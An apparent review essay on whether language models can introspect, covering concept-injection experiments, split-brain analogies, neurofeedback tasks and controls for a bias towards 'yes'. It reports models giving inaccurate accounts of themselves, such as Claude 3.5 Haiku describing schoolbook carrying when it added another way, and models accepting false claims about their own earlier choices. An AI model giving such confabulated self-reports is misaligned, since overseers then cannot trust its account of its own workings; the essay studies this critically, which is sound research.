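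In a similar test, Wu asked fifteen models about choices they hadn't made, but changed only the text. A model picked the better of two answers and gave its reasons, and Wu calmly told it that it had picked the other one. Nine of the models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. In one case where DeepSeek-V3 accepted the claim, it argued for the answer it had just called unhelpful. The earlier reply was still in the conversation, so a model could catch the error by rereading it. When that reply contained only the choice and no reasons, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected it almost every time. Wu concludes that some models are only matching text. The test can't show whether the others do more, because they could still read their choice in the conversation.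 Lindsey's experiment is better evidence about internal access because he kept the text the same and changed the activations.

Some of Lindsey's failed injection trials also look like split-brain findings. With "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting a thought, then remarked that the ocean was calm. The model explains nothing, so this is closer to the patient who denies seeing a picture and then picks out the matching object than to the shovel story. Lindsey calls such cases clear failures, but adds that the model may have detected the thought and something else, such as an impulse to refuse, may have masked the detection. Injecting "dust" at high strengths produced the claim that there was a faint speck of dust, as if it were in view. The patient who blamed dry air for thirst similarly mistook an internal cause for an external one.

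The models' failures must have a different cause, though. The speech areas of a patient's brain lack access to the picture because a surgeon has cut the fibres that would have carried the information. Claude's connections are intact, so later layers can read what earlier ones added to the residual stream, and the injected concept of the ocean evidently influenced the wording of the reply. The information was available somewhere in the model, but the computation that produced the "no" didn't use it.

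### Why the yes is a poor match

In the shovel experiment, the experimenter asked for a reason after the patient had pointed, so the patient was explaining something they could both see. A model that opens its reply with "yes" has not yet done anything it could explain. The model also reports the hidden cause, whereas the patient never mentioned snow. To match the model, he would have had to say, before either hand moved, that there was a second picture.

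The questions also differ. "Why did you do that?" presupposes a reason, and almost any sensible reason will sound right. "Is something there?" has a correct answer on every trial, and the experimenter knows it. Someone who only invents plausible stories can answer the first question without being caught, but will do no better than chance on the second. They can't tell which trials are which, so however often they say yes overall, they can't say it more often when something is there.

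An experimenter could put the second question to a split-brain patient, showing a picture on the left in half the trials. If the standard account is right, the patient would say no every time. That resembles the roughly four in five trials on which Opus 4.1 fails, but it doesn't help explain the successes. If de Haan and colleagues are right, the patient would often say yes correctly but then be unable to name the picture. The patient doesn't invent a yes on either account. Lederman and Mahowald describe their models much as de Haan and colleagues describe patients, as detecting an injection and guessing its content.

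A split-brain patient might detect a picture by cueing herself with a small eye movement. Her answer would be correct, but she would have got it from her own behaviour. The equivalent in a model is reading its own output, which Lindsey's internality criterion excludes. His evidence that the model isn't doing this is that its yes comes early in the response.

The woman who laughed offers a better comparison. Her laughter came from her right hemisphere but carried no information about the picture, so she looked for a cause and settled on the machine. An injection might likewise disturb a model's processing in some unspecific way, just after the model has read in the prompt that a researcher injects thoughts on half the trials. "An injected thought" would then be the obvious explanation, as the funny machine was for her, and it would be correct only because the prompt had supplied it. This would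 help to explain why Opus 4.1 rarely described anything like an injection when Lindsey asked, without explaining the setup, whether it was experiencing anything unusual.

Even then, the disturbance would have to affect the answer from inside, before there was any behaviour to interpret. The model would be labelling a real internal signal, with help from the prompt. Whether that counts as introspection depends partly on what people do when they report on themselves. If Carruthers is right, people's accurate reports of their own beliefs are interpretations too, so interpretation alone doesn't make a report a confabulation. The patient with the shovel explained his choice wrongly because he had to interpret it without access to the snow scene.

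## Why a model's self-report in text is easy to fabricate

A language model can invent an account of itself even when no connection between its parts has been cut. In pretraining, it learns to continue text full of people describing what they think, feel and intend. It can then answer "What's on your mind?" as a person would, whether or not anything in its activations corresponds to the answer. Lindsey acknowledges that the training data gives models "a playbook for acting like introspective agents".

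Post-training teaches a model statements about itself, such as that it is a transformer, which it could repeat whatever its architecture. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives a less obvious example. Suppose a model correctly says it is bad at three-digit multiplication. If its training data included many examples of people marking its multiplication wrong, another model trained on those examples could say the same thing about it, so the statement doesn't show inside knowledge. Without such examples, the statement might show inside knowledge. Readers can't tell which case applies from the statement alone, and few people outside the developer know what the training data contained.

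A well-trained model would produce convincing self-reports, even true ones, with or without access to its own state. The sceptic therefore doesn't have to claim that self-reports are usually false.

### Explaining a sum by the wrong method

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the mechanisms active inside the model during the calculation and found several working in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

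Schoolbooks explain addition as carrying the 1. The model probably learned to add from text containing correct sums, and learned to explain addition from people who use the schoolbook method. Nothing in its training required its explanation to match how it adds.

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compare this with a case from the same study in which the model correctly described how it had calculated 5 × √0.64, rounded down to a whole number. They conclude that models can sometimes monitor their own computations, but not reliably. The correct report is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the model had used the textbook method for that problem (take the root, multiply, round down). A model that always recited the textbook method would also be right about the root and wrong about the sum, as Haiku was.

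A model can also be right about itself by relying on a cue. The circuit study examined how a model distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and Lindsey points out that this mechanism appears to work separately from the one that retrieves facts about the person. So a model may correctly say "I don't know who that is" because the name is unfamiliar, without checking what it knows about the person. Singh and colleagues note that people judge their own memories in a similar way.

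### Answers that nobody can mark

Researchers could check the model's account of the sum because they had traced the computation, but in most conversations there is nothing to check a self-report against. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes on 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. He thinks the model may still be able to detect an injection, though less well, when nobody has explained the setup. But the training-data argument predicts the false alarms, since people asked that question often find something to mention.

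If half of all trials contained an injection, a yes to this question would raise the probability of an injection from 50% to 42/(42 + 20), or about 68%. A yes to the main prompt would raise it to about 87%, using the cautious figures from earlier. "Unusual" is also so vague that a yes is hard to call wrong. A model could truthfully answer that the question itself was unusual.

Researchers also usually can't check the model's commentary after a correct yes. They could test Opus 4.1's description of the capital-letters thought as "overly intense" by varying the injection strength and checking whether the model's talk of intensity rose and fell with it. Other details can't be tested this way. With vectors for "shutdown" and "appreciation", the model claimed to have an emotional response to the injection, but Lindsey says his experiment was not designed to test whether anything in the model corresponded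 to that claim.

The name a model gives an injected thought can't always be checked. Lindsey also injected random vectors, and concept vectors with their signs reversed. When the model reported a thought on these trials, it named things such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no pattern he could find. He suspects that the model made the names up, but he can't be sure, because nobody knows what those vectors represent in the model. Even if it did make them up, it could still have detected the injection.

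### When the input gives the answer away

Ji-An and colleagues tried to give self-reports an answer key by computing the right answers from the model's own activations. They adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a live reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it. Their version for language models works like this:

1. The researchers choose a direction w in the model's activation space.
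2. They run the model on a sentence, average its activations over the sentence's tokens to get a vector h, and compute the score w · h.
3. They turn the score into a label, 1 if it is high and 0 if it is low.
4. They fill a prompt with sentences and their labels, add a new sentence, and have the model predict its label.

The prompt doesn't explain what the labels measure. The sentences are first-person descriptions of moral and immoral acts. One direction was chosen because it best separated the moral sentences from the immoral ones. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most across sentences.

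Llama-3.1-8B predicted the labels better with more examples. It did best with the morality direction, and better with components that captured a lot of variation than with those that captured little. Its accuracy stayed well below the theoretical maximum. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that the model can monitor its activations, but only within a "metacognitive space" much smaller than its full activation space.

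The difficulty is that the activations themselves come from the sentence. If h depends only on the sentence x, then so does the label:

label = g(x)

Anyone who can work out g from the examples can predict the label without access to the model's activations. A person would soon work out g for the morality direction after seeing that "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" had one label and "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" had the other. Lindsey raised this possibility, and Ji-An and colleagues say they don't claim to have found abilities beyond ordinary in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

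Singh and colleagues tested the objection with two controls. For the principal components, they trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the model's input embeddings, which are the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer. They averaged the embeddings over each sentence, so the probes had no information even about word order. With the same number of examples, the probes did at least as well as the language models.

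For the morality direction, the researchers shuffled the moral labels before using them to find a direction. Each sentence still had a definite score along the resulting direction in the model's activation space, but the score no longer matched anything a reader could recognise. A model that could read its own activations might still have predicted the labels, but accuracy fell close to what always guessing the more common label would achieve. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-70B with both controls and for a Qwen model with the shuffled labels.

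The probes show that the component labels could be predicted without privileged access, but not that the language models used the same shortcut. The shuffled labels are harder to interpret, because a model might have access to directions that matter to its processing but not to an arbitrary one. Ji-An and colleagues had already found that some directions are much easier to report than others. Singh and colleagues accept that a better version of the task might still require privileged access, but their controls remove the reason for thinking that this version did.

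*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the same method to conflicting beliefs. A prompt might state that George Auriol worked in London, when the model had learned that he worked in Paris, and then ask where he worked. The researchers measured how strongly each answer appeared in the model's activations, sorted the results into three classes, and had the model predict the class. Models were right 42% to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained probes on the embeddings of just two names, such as "Paris" and "London". These probes were right 48% to 57% of the time and beat the model in every comparison.

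In that study, the researchers also injected a vector for the false answer, which made the model predict a stronger belief in that answer. They take this as evidence that the model monitors its beliefs. Singh and colleagues reply that the model could have been working out its prediction from the names, and that the injection disturbed this calculation. The injection shows that the model's state affects its report, but not that the model has any knowledge of that state.

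Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to push their activations towards a given label, and the same doubt arises. A model that has worked out that label 1 goes with kindness can succeed by writing a kind sentence. When the experimenters supplied the sentence, the effect was much smaller. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) tested this again with a stricter design on four open models and found significant control only in some settings. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) has a different model write the sentences in some sessions, so the model under test can't succeed by choosing them.

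### Reports that human text could not supply

The training-data argument has a limit, because a model can't copy a fact about itself from human writing if no human wrote it down. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created such facts at random. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. Each decision involved five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, with random weights between −100 and +100. The character preferred the option with the higher weighted total, so a negative weight on floor area would make Macbeth favour smaller condos.

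The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character and never showed them the weights behind those choices. They then had the models make a fresh set of choices and used these to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. Those conversations contained no choices, so the models couldn't infer the weights from them.

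| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned weights and weights used in choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and reports by the original, untrained models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used and reports by the trained models | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so they are informative but imprecise. Judging by the original models' reports, common sense about condos would not have produced this correlation. The further training also improved reports about preferences the researchers had not instilled, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. For comparison, the highest correlation researchers have found between people's reported and actual decision weights is about 0.80.

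These models weren't reciting human descriptions of inner life, but Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether they introspected. Learning to choose small condos could have taught them, as a side effect, to describe Macbeth as someone who likes small condos, and they could then have retrieved that description like any other fact. The experiment also concerns lasting preferences, which an outsider can estimate by watching enough choices, as the researchers did. An injected thought lasts for only one trial, so the model can't have stored a fact about it in advance.

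Binder and colleagues asked whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In a typical question, a model has to say what the second character of its answer would be if it continued "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should say "u". The researchers trained one model to answer such questions about itself and a second model to answer them about the first, using the same number of examples. On new kinds of task, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, 49.4% against 36.6%.

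The researchers then trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. None of the training questions asked GPT-4o to predict what it would do. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If GPT-4o had been repeating a memorised self-description, its predictions would have kept matching the old behaviour.

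One possible explanation is self-simulation, in which the model starts to compute its answer internally, then reads off the second character. This would explain why the models did badly at predicting features of long answers, such as the main character of a story, which they couldn't compute in one pass. Self-simulation would give the model information that an outsider lacks. But as Singh and colleagues point out, it needs only the ordinary computation of an answer plus one more step, with no representation of the model's own state. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling and to keep "introspection" for reports about internal states.

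*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) questions this comparison because differences in training may make one model better at predicting itself without any introspection. According to Lindsey, that line of work found that models are generally better at predicting similar models, and that a model's only advantage in predicting itself is that no other model is as similar to it. The advantage also disappears on some questions. GPT-4o correctly predicted whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user 76.5% of the time, compared with 74.5% for Llama itself.

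Neither experiment gives much reason to trust what a model says about itself in an ordinary chat. Before training, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 32.6% of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed the most common answer.

### Internal states that nobody injected

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, challenges the sceptic with evidence from inside the model. It looks for representations that arise in normal use and that the model could put into words. Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures each activation's effect on the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts (*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). The researchers call the representations it finds the J-space.

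Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the J-space as a "reportable subframe" within a band of intermediate layers. The model can use its contents for more than reporting. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost more complex abilities.

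So naturally occurring internal states can shape what a model says, and its self-descriptions are not always baseless. But the lens selects representations that tend to come out as words, so it isn't surprising that the model can report them. A state that represents France and makes the model say "France" is no better evidence of self-knowledge than the "love" in Lindsey's example.

Most processing, including grammar and the recall of simple facts, also takes place outside the J-space. A speculative explanation for the addition case is that the mechanism that estimated the size of the sum lies outside it too. Haiku would then have been unable to put that step into words, and would have described the method taught in school instead.

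### What injection adds

In an injection experiment, unlike an ordinary conversation, the researcher has a record of the state that the model is supposed to report. The researcher chooses what to inject after the model's training has ended, so neither the training text nor a learned preference can contain the answer. The prompt doesn't contain it either. The probes that matched Llama on the neurofeedback task would do no better than chance here, because an injection at a later layer leaves the input embeddings unchanged. Singh and colleagues accept that this test meets their requirement of privileged access by design.

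The researcher's record covers only what the researcher changed in the model. So if a model correctly answers yes after a researcher injects the thought of bread, that is weak evidence that its account of how it added two numbers is right.

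## Whether the injection simply pushes the model towards yes

An injection could make a model say yes without the model detecting anything. Adding a large vector disturbs the model's computation, including its confidence in its answer. Without an injection, the models in these experiments almost always answer no to the detection question, so lower confidence would be visible only as more yeses. Those yeses would come at the start of the reply, on injection trials but not on control trials, which is the pattern Lindsey found.

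The scores behind the answer make the objection more precise. Before a model writes its first word, it has a score for "yes" and a score for "no". If it must choose between these two words, only the difference between the scores matters:

d = score for "yes" − score for "no"

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose d is −8 for the detection question, so the model says yes on about 0.03% of trials. An injection that adds 6 raises d to −2, and the model says yes on about 12% of trials. Suppose the same injection also adds 6 when the question is whether the Earth is flat, where d starts at −15. That raises d to −9, and the model says yes on about 0.01% of trials. The injection raised d equally on both questions, but a researcher who only counts yes answers would see an effect only on the detection question. A fair comparison needs either control questions on which the model is about as unsure as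 it is on the detection question, or a measurement of d itself.

### Questions with an obvious answer

In *Introspection or confusion?* (2025), Victor Godet measured this difference in Mistral-Small, an open model with 22 billion parameters. He told the model it was being tested for sensitivity to its own activations, asked whether it detected an injected thought, and required a one-word answer. The vector was the difference between "Hi! How are you?" and the same greeting in capitals, added at the last token of the prompt. Without the vector, the model always said no. With it, the model sometimes said yes, but it also sometimes said yes when asked whether it believed that 1+1=3. When he varied the layer and strength, d rose and fell in much the same way for both questions. He saw the same effect in Qwen and Llama models with as few as half a billion parameters.

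Godet's explanation is that d is close to zero on average, so a disturbance tends to pull a very negative d back towards zero. At a strength of about 6, the Mistral model said yes to the detection question and no to 1+1=3, although d had shifted similarly for both. Anyone who tested only that strength would have concluded that the model could detect injections.

He limits this claim to small models, and it may not hold for all of those. A commenter on his post repeated the comparison, mostly on two Gemma 2 models, using vectors for single words and Anthropic's longer prompt. For some words, the answers to both questions shifted together, but for others, such as "logic" in the 27-billion-parameter model, only the answer to the detection question moved towards yes. This happened more often in the larger model.

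Lindsey had already tested for a general bias towards yes. While injecting the same concept vectors, he asked 20 yes-or-no questions whose correct answer is no. Ten were about facts ("Do penguins live at the North Pole?") and ten were about the model ("Do you get tired?"). The injections did not increase the rate of yes answers. This rules out a push strong enough to turn any no into a yes, but not a weaker one, because the model may be much surer of its answers to these questions than of whether a thought was injected.

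He also tested random vectors. If any disturbance of a given size could produce a yes, a random vector should work as well as a concept vector of the same length. In Opus 4.1, random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then the model detected an injection on only 9 of 100 trials. But a random vector may disturb the model less than a concept vector of the same length does.

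Agastya Sridharan extended Godet's comparison to 14 open models in *Introspection or entropy?* (2026). For each model, he took the shift in d on the detection question and subtracted the shift on factual questions such as whether the Earth is flat. The average difference was 0.013, which is indistinguishable from zero, but individual models differed in opposite directions. The detection question shifted by 4.14 more than the factual questions in a small Qwen model, and by 2.83 less in a larger one. A model's leaning before the injection predicted the shift better than the topic of the question did. The more firmly the model would have said no, the further the injection moved it towards yes.

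If the injection weakens confidence, it should also make a firm yes less firm. Sridharan tested this with questions such as whether the Earth is round. In several models, including a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the injection moved the answer towards no, which fits a loss of confidence but not a general push towards yes. The results for individual models were messy, and in the smallest Gemma model the answer moved further towards yes. "Yes-bias" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what is often a general loss of certainty.

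One of the *Latent Introspection* researchers replied that Sridharan had left the vector active while the model answered, which adds noise just as the model picks a word. *Latent Introspection* removes the vector before then. Lederman and Mahowald compared the two procedures in Qwen3-235B and found that stopping the injection at the end of the question hardly changed the detection rate. So the yes doesn't depend on a disturbance at the moment of answering, though it could still depend on an earlier one, whose effects remain in the stored keys and values.

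Lederman and Mahowald also repeated Lindsey's 20 questions on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 750 injection trials per question for each model. They injected the ten concepts that each model had detected most often. Without an injection, Qwen correctly answered no to 18 of the questions. With an injection, it still answered no to 17 of those 18 at least 97% of the time. The exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which it answered yes on 22.7% of trials. Llama's only notable exception was whether snakes have eyelids, to which it answered yes on 11.2% of trials.

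They then used the logit lens, a method that reads off which word a model would favour at an intermediate layer, to follow the balance between "yes" and "no" through the network. On these 20 questions, leaving out the ones a model got wrong without an injection, the injections mostly left the balance unchanged or shifted it further towards "no". On the detection question, they shifted it strongly towards "yes", even on trials where the model went on to answer "no". This is the best evidence that, in these two large models, the injection doesn't push the model equally towards "yes" on all questions.

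### Hands, a cow and another model

The detection question, unlike the questions about penguins, follows a description of a researcher who can alter the model and will do so on half the trials. The injection might make the model say yes to any question with this setup. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald kept the setup and changed what the researcher claimed to be doing.

In one version, the researcher claims to be able to give the model hands it can feel, then asks whether it has them. Other versions ask about touch, visual images and whether the model can see the researcher's face. Another tells the model that Donald Trump injects thoughts into a cow's mind on half the trials, and asks whether he is doing so now. In every version, the experimenters inject an ordinary concept vector into Qwen while it answers. With the injection at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said it felt hands on 29%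 of trials and said Trump was injecting thoughts into the cow on 16.3% of coherent trials. Without an injection, it always gave the right answer about the cow.

These rates are far above those for penguins and phone calls, so the build-up has a large effect. They were all still lower than the rate for the real detection question at the same layers, and Lederman and Mahowald take this as a sign that the model has some genuine access to its state. They point out that Qwen is more likely to affirm something a researcher can do than an impossible bodily experience. But we would expect the same ordering if the injection only made the model less confident. A model is presumably less sure that it has no injected thought than that it has no hands, and a less certain "no" is easier to overturn.

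In the other-model control, Qwen answers a question about another AI model's thoughts instead of its own. It reads a transcript in which a researcher gives the other model the usual explanation and asks it the usual question. The transcript stops before that model answers, and Qwen has to say whether the researcher injected a thought into the other model. Qwen can't work this out from the transcript. Meanwhile, the experimenters inject a vector into Qwen itself.

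At many layers, Qwen answered yes about the other model as often as it did about itself, and at some strengths more often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that, at those layers, the injection produces a yes to any question of this form, and that the ordinary detection reports there are not good evidence of introspection. A model could also fail this control because it detects a real disturbance but attributes it to the other model, having just read about that model's injected thoughts. We can't tell from the yes rates alone which explanation is right, but under either one, the yes would not be a correct report about the model's own state.

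Injections at some layers passed this test, and the gap between Qwen's answers about itself and its answers about the other model was widest at layers 20 to 35, at injection strengths 5 and 6. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence of "direct access", meaning that the model read its own state instead of inferring that something was odd.

They have since lost confidence in that reading, because the other-model prompt is also much longer than the ordinary one. They wrote equally long prompts in which Qwen reads a transcript of a conversation between a researcher and "yourself". Yes rates at the early layers were low with these prompts too, even when Qwen was asked to go by its "current internals". Much of the gap came from the length of the prompt rather than from whose thoughts Qwen was asked about.

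A short version of the other-model prompt avoids this problem. The researcher addresses two models, Qwen and "Chat", and asks Qwen whether it detects an injected thought in Chat. Qwen answered yes far more often than with the long version, but often still significantly less than when asked about itself. This smaller gap supports direct access, but the setup relies on an unfamiliar third speaker, and Lederman and Mahowald are wary of drawing strong conclusions from it.

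### Looking for a single "yes" direction

Gemma3-27B detects some injected concepts much more often than others. One simple explanation is that some concept vectors point partly in a direction that makes the model say yes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests this with 500 concepts, divided into 242 that the model detected on at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often.

They averaged the vectors in each group and took the difference between the averages as the best candidate for a "yes" direction. Scaled to length 1, call it u. Any concept vector v then splits into two parts, its projection along u and a residual r that contains everything else:

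v = (v · u)u + r

For example, let u = (1, 0, 0) and v = (5, 2, 1). The projection of v onto u is 5, and the residual is (0, 2, 1). If an undetected concept has a projection of −1, swapping the projections turns v into (−1, 2, 1). Swapping the residuals instead keeps the 5 and replaces the 2 and the 1.

If the projection alone decided the answer, then giving a detected concept the projection of an undetected one should bring its detection rate down to the level of the undetected group. Swapping the residual should make no difference. The results were quite different:

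| Change to the vector | Detection rate, detected concepts | Detection rate, undetected concepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Projection swapped with the other group | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Residual swapped with the other group | 44.4% | 32.8% |

The two groups start 57.3 points apart, and each swap closes between 38% and 47% of that gap. So one direction has a large influence on detection, but the rest of the vector matters almost as much. The logit lens associates one end of this direction with "facts" and "knowledge" and the other with "confused" and "ambiguous", so the direction doesn't seem to stand for "yes".

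In a further test, the experimenters took pairs of concepts, A and B, and injected the difference A − B and, separately, its opposite, B − A. If a single direction controlled the answer, one of these would push the model towards yes and the other would push it away, so at most one could trigger a detection. Both injections triggered a detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of undetected concepts.

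These results count against a "yes" direction, but less against Godet's objection, which doesn't require one. A disturbance that merely makes the model less sure of its "no" could work equally well in both directions. Godet's account is harder to reconcile with the contrast between 23.3% and 3.2%. If any large disturbance were enough, pairs of undetected concepts should do about as well as pairs of detected ones. Macar and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that longer vectors are simply easier to detect. The model must therefore respond much more strongly to some kinds of disturbance than to others. A detector would do this, but so would a model that is just easier to confuse in some directions. Removing the 200 internal features that most promote "yes" made no meaningful difference to detection, which helps distinguish these possibilities.

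### Saying yes to get to talk about bread

The injection might also make a yes more likely indirectly, because answering yes gives the model a chance to talk about the injected concept. Lindsey's variant of the prompt offers the same chance after a no, and Opus 4.1 still had an 18% success rate with it, which counts against this explanation.

Macar and colleagues used this variant with Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, and added a stricter one. In the stricter variant, the model is told it will be rewarded for detecting an injection but penalized for mentioning any concept, so it has no reason to say yes just to talk about an injected concept such as bread. Both models kept moderate detection rates with both prompts and made no false claims on control trials. They did the same with a prompt that gave the injection rate as 20% and included an instruction to be conservative.

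This makes it unlikely that the model answers yes in order to mention the concept. It provides little evidence about a general loss of confidence, since a model that has become unsure of its "no" would be unsure whatever it could talk about next. The Qwen trials also used layer 75, far from the early layers where Lederman and Mahowald found the widest gap between Qwen's answers about itself and about another model.

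Macar and colleagues also tested a prompt that required a "Detection: Yes/No" format. Gemma3-27B detected far fewer injections with this prompt, but Qwen3-235B was not impaired. Godet and Sridharan both forced the model to reply with a single word, so their tests may miss an ability that some smaller models show in free text.

### Asking where the thought is

A month after his post on confusion, Godet published *Introspection via localization* (2025), which uses a task without a yes-or-no answer. The model reads five short numbered sentences, and he injects a concept vector over one of them. He writes the start of the model's reply, including the claim to have detected a thought, so the model only has to supply the sentence number. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

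When Godet injected a vector over one of five sentences at layer 18 of 62, Gemma3-27B identified the right sentence in 98% of 50 predictions. Models with around a billion parameters also did better than chance, and accuracy rose with size. A push towards "yes" can't explain this, because the question assumes an injection and asks only where it was. Confusion can't explain it either, because a confused model would pick the wrong sentence. Godet also injected each vector over all five sentences in turn, so a vector that simply made the answer "3" more likely would lead to a right answer only once in five attempts.

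A commenter suggested that the vector might mark its sentence as the answer to any question. When Godet asked "Which sentence do you prefer?" instead, accuracy fell to chance. But another commenter found that Qwen 2.5 14B did at least as well when asked which sentence was abstract as when asked about injected thoughts. Many of Godet's vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may have made a sentence seem more abstract. Godet thinks it makes sense for a model to perceive an injected thought this way. However, a model could then find the sentence by judging what it appears to say, without treating anything as its own thought.

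Every trial in the task also includes an injection, so the task can't show whether a model can detect that one has occurred. The best layer was early in the network, while Lindsey's was about two thirds of the way through, and the two tasks may rely on different mechanisms. Godet's second post does establish that an injection leaves usable information about its position, even in small models of the kind he had earlier found to be merely confused.

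### How much of the yes a push can explain

In some small models, a push towards yes may fully explain the yes answers. Godet found this in Mistral-Small, and *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* found the same in Llama-3.1-8B. A yes from a model of this size is poor evidence that it detected the injection, unless d has moved much further on the detection question than on comparable controls.

In Qwen3-235B, how much the push towards yes could explain depends on the layer. At layers where the model says yes just as often when asked about another model, the push could account for all of its detections. At layer 30, Lederman and Mahowald report an average detection rate of 53.9% across strengths, against 29% for the hands question and 16.3% for the cow question at the highest strength. Simple subtraction suggests that the push accounts for between a third and a half of the yes answers, and that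 something specific to the detection question accounts for the rest.

That estimate is rough, because percentages are a poor measure of how hard an injection pushes. By the formula for P(yes), the gap between 53.9% and 29% corresponds to a difference in d of about 1, and the gap between 53.9% and 16.3% to about 1.8. If, before any injection, Qwen favours "no" by only that much more on the hands and cow questions than on the injected-thought question, the same push on all three would produce all three rates. The logit lens readings make this less likely, since the injections tended to favour "no" on the 20 ordinary questions, but Lederman and Mahowald report readings only for those questions. Measuring d for the hands and cow questions, with and without an injection, would be a much better test.

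The push towards yes is harder to measure in Opus 4.1, because Lindsey's controls were all ordinary questions, the kind that Qwen also passed easily. His results rule out a model that says yes to everything, but not one that, when disturbed, says yes to whatever a researcher claims to have done to it.

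## Whether the model knows what was injected or guesses it

Even if a model detects an injected thought, it may not know what the thought is. Lederman and Mahowald think the model's yes is introspective, but that when asked to name the thought, the model either gives a stock answer or is steered to the right one by the injection. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own choices.

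Some researchers call detection "content-agnostic" when the model notices an injection without registering what was injected. If the detection mechanism also registered the content, wrong answers should often be close in meaning to the injected concept, such as "cold" for snow. Changes that make the model better or worse at naming the concept should also tend to affect detection.

### How often two large models get the name right

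Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts, Lindsey's 50 and 771 other common nouns, into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The rates below are averages over several injection strengths.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Injection trials | 61,575 | 26,272 |
| Highest detection rate | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Lowest detection rate | 3.6% (layer 80) | 4.3% (layer 70) |
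| Highest rate of correct naming | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| Lowest rate of correct naming | 1.3% (layer 80) | 0.7% (layer 80) |
| False positives | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

With so few control trials, the actual false positive rates could still be several percent. This hardly matters at layer 30, where both models say yes far more often, but Qwen's 3.6% at layer 80 could consist entirely of false positives.

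The rates also leave out incoherent replies. Qwen named concepts best at layer 70, in a range of layers where its share of coherent replies drops sharply, so the 13.9% is a share of only the coherent replies.

The judge's instructions accept any name in the same "semantic neighborhood" as the injected concept, so "cold" counts as correct for snow and "animal" for deer. Even by this loose standard, Qwen's naming rate did not exceed 13.9% at any layer, so at most about a quarter of its yeses at layer 30 came with an acceptable name. For Llama, about 41% of yeses at layer 30 did.

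### Why steering can supply the right name

Naming the injected concept correctly is weak evidence that the model knows what the researcher injected, because the concept vector can produce the word directly. Suppose a model has written "Yes, the thought is about" and its next word will be either "apple" or "bread". Without an injection, "apple" scores 6 higher than "bread". A bread vector that adds 4 to the score for "bread" leaves "apple" ahead by 2, and the model says "bread" about 12% of the time. A vector that adds 8 puts "bread" ahead by 2, and the model says it about 88% of the time.

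In this example, the model has a default answer, which the steering is sometimes strong enough to replace. The model never looks up what the researcher injected.

Wrong names are more informative. Steering can't explain them, so they show what the model says when it has to rely on something else.

### Mostly apples

Of Qwen's 4,733 replies that named a specific wrong concept, 3,542 (74.8%) named "apple". Apple wasn't one of the 821 concepts, so it was never injected. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21.3%, and "dog" ranked high for both models.

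For Qwen, "apple" seems to be the standard example of a word. Asked to "Name a word", it gives "apple" a probability of 97%, though this falls to 2.4% for "Pick a random word". Llama's most likely answer to "Name a word" is "Cloud", and it gives "apple" a probability of only 0.01%. Lederman and Mahowald don't know why Llama still says "apple" so often after an injection.

Models also sometimes say "apple" when nothing has been injected. Lindsey tested a version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, and it sometimes claimed to detect a thought on control trials. It most often named "apple" and "elephant". An "apple" on an injection trial therefore need not reflect anything about the injected concept.

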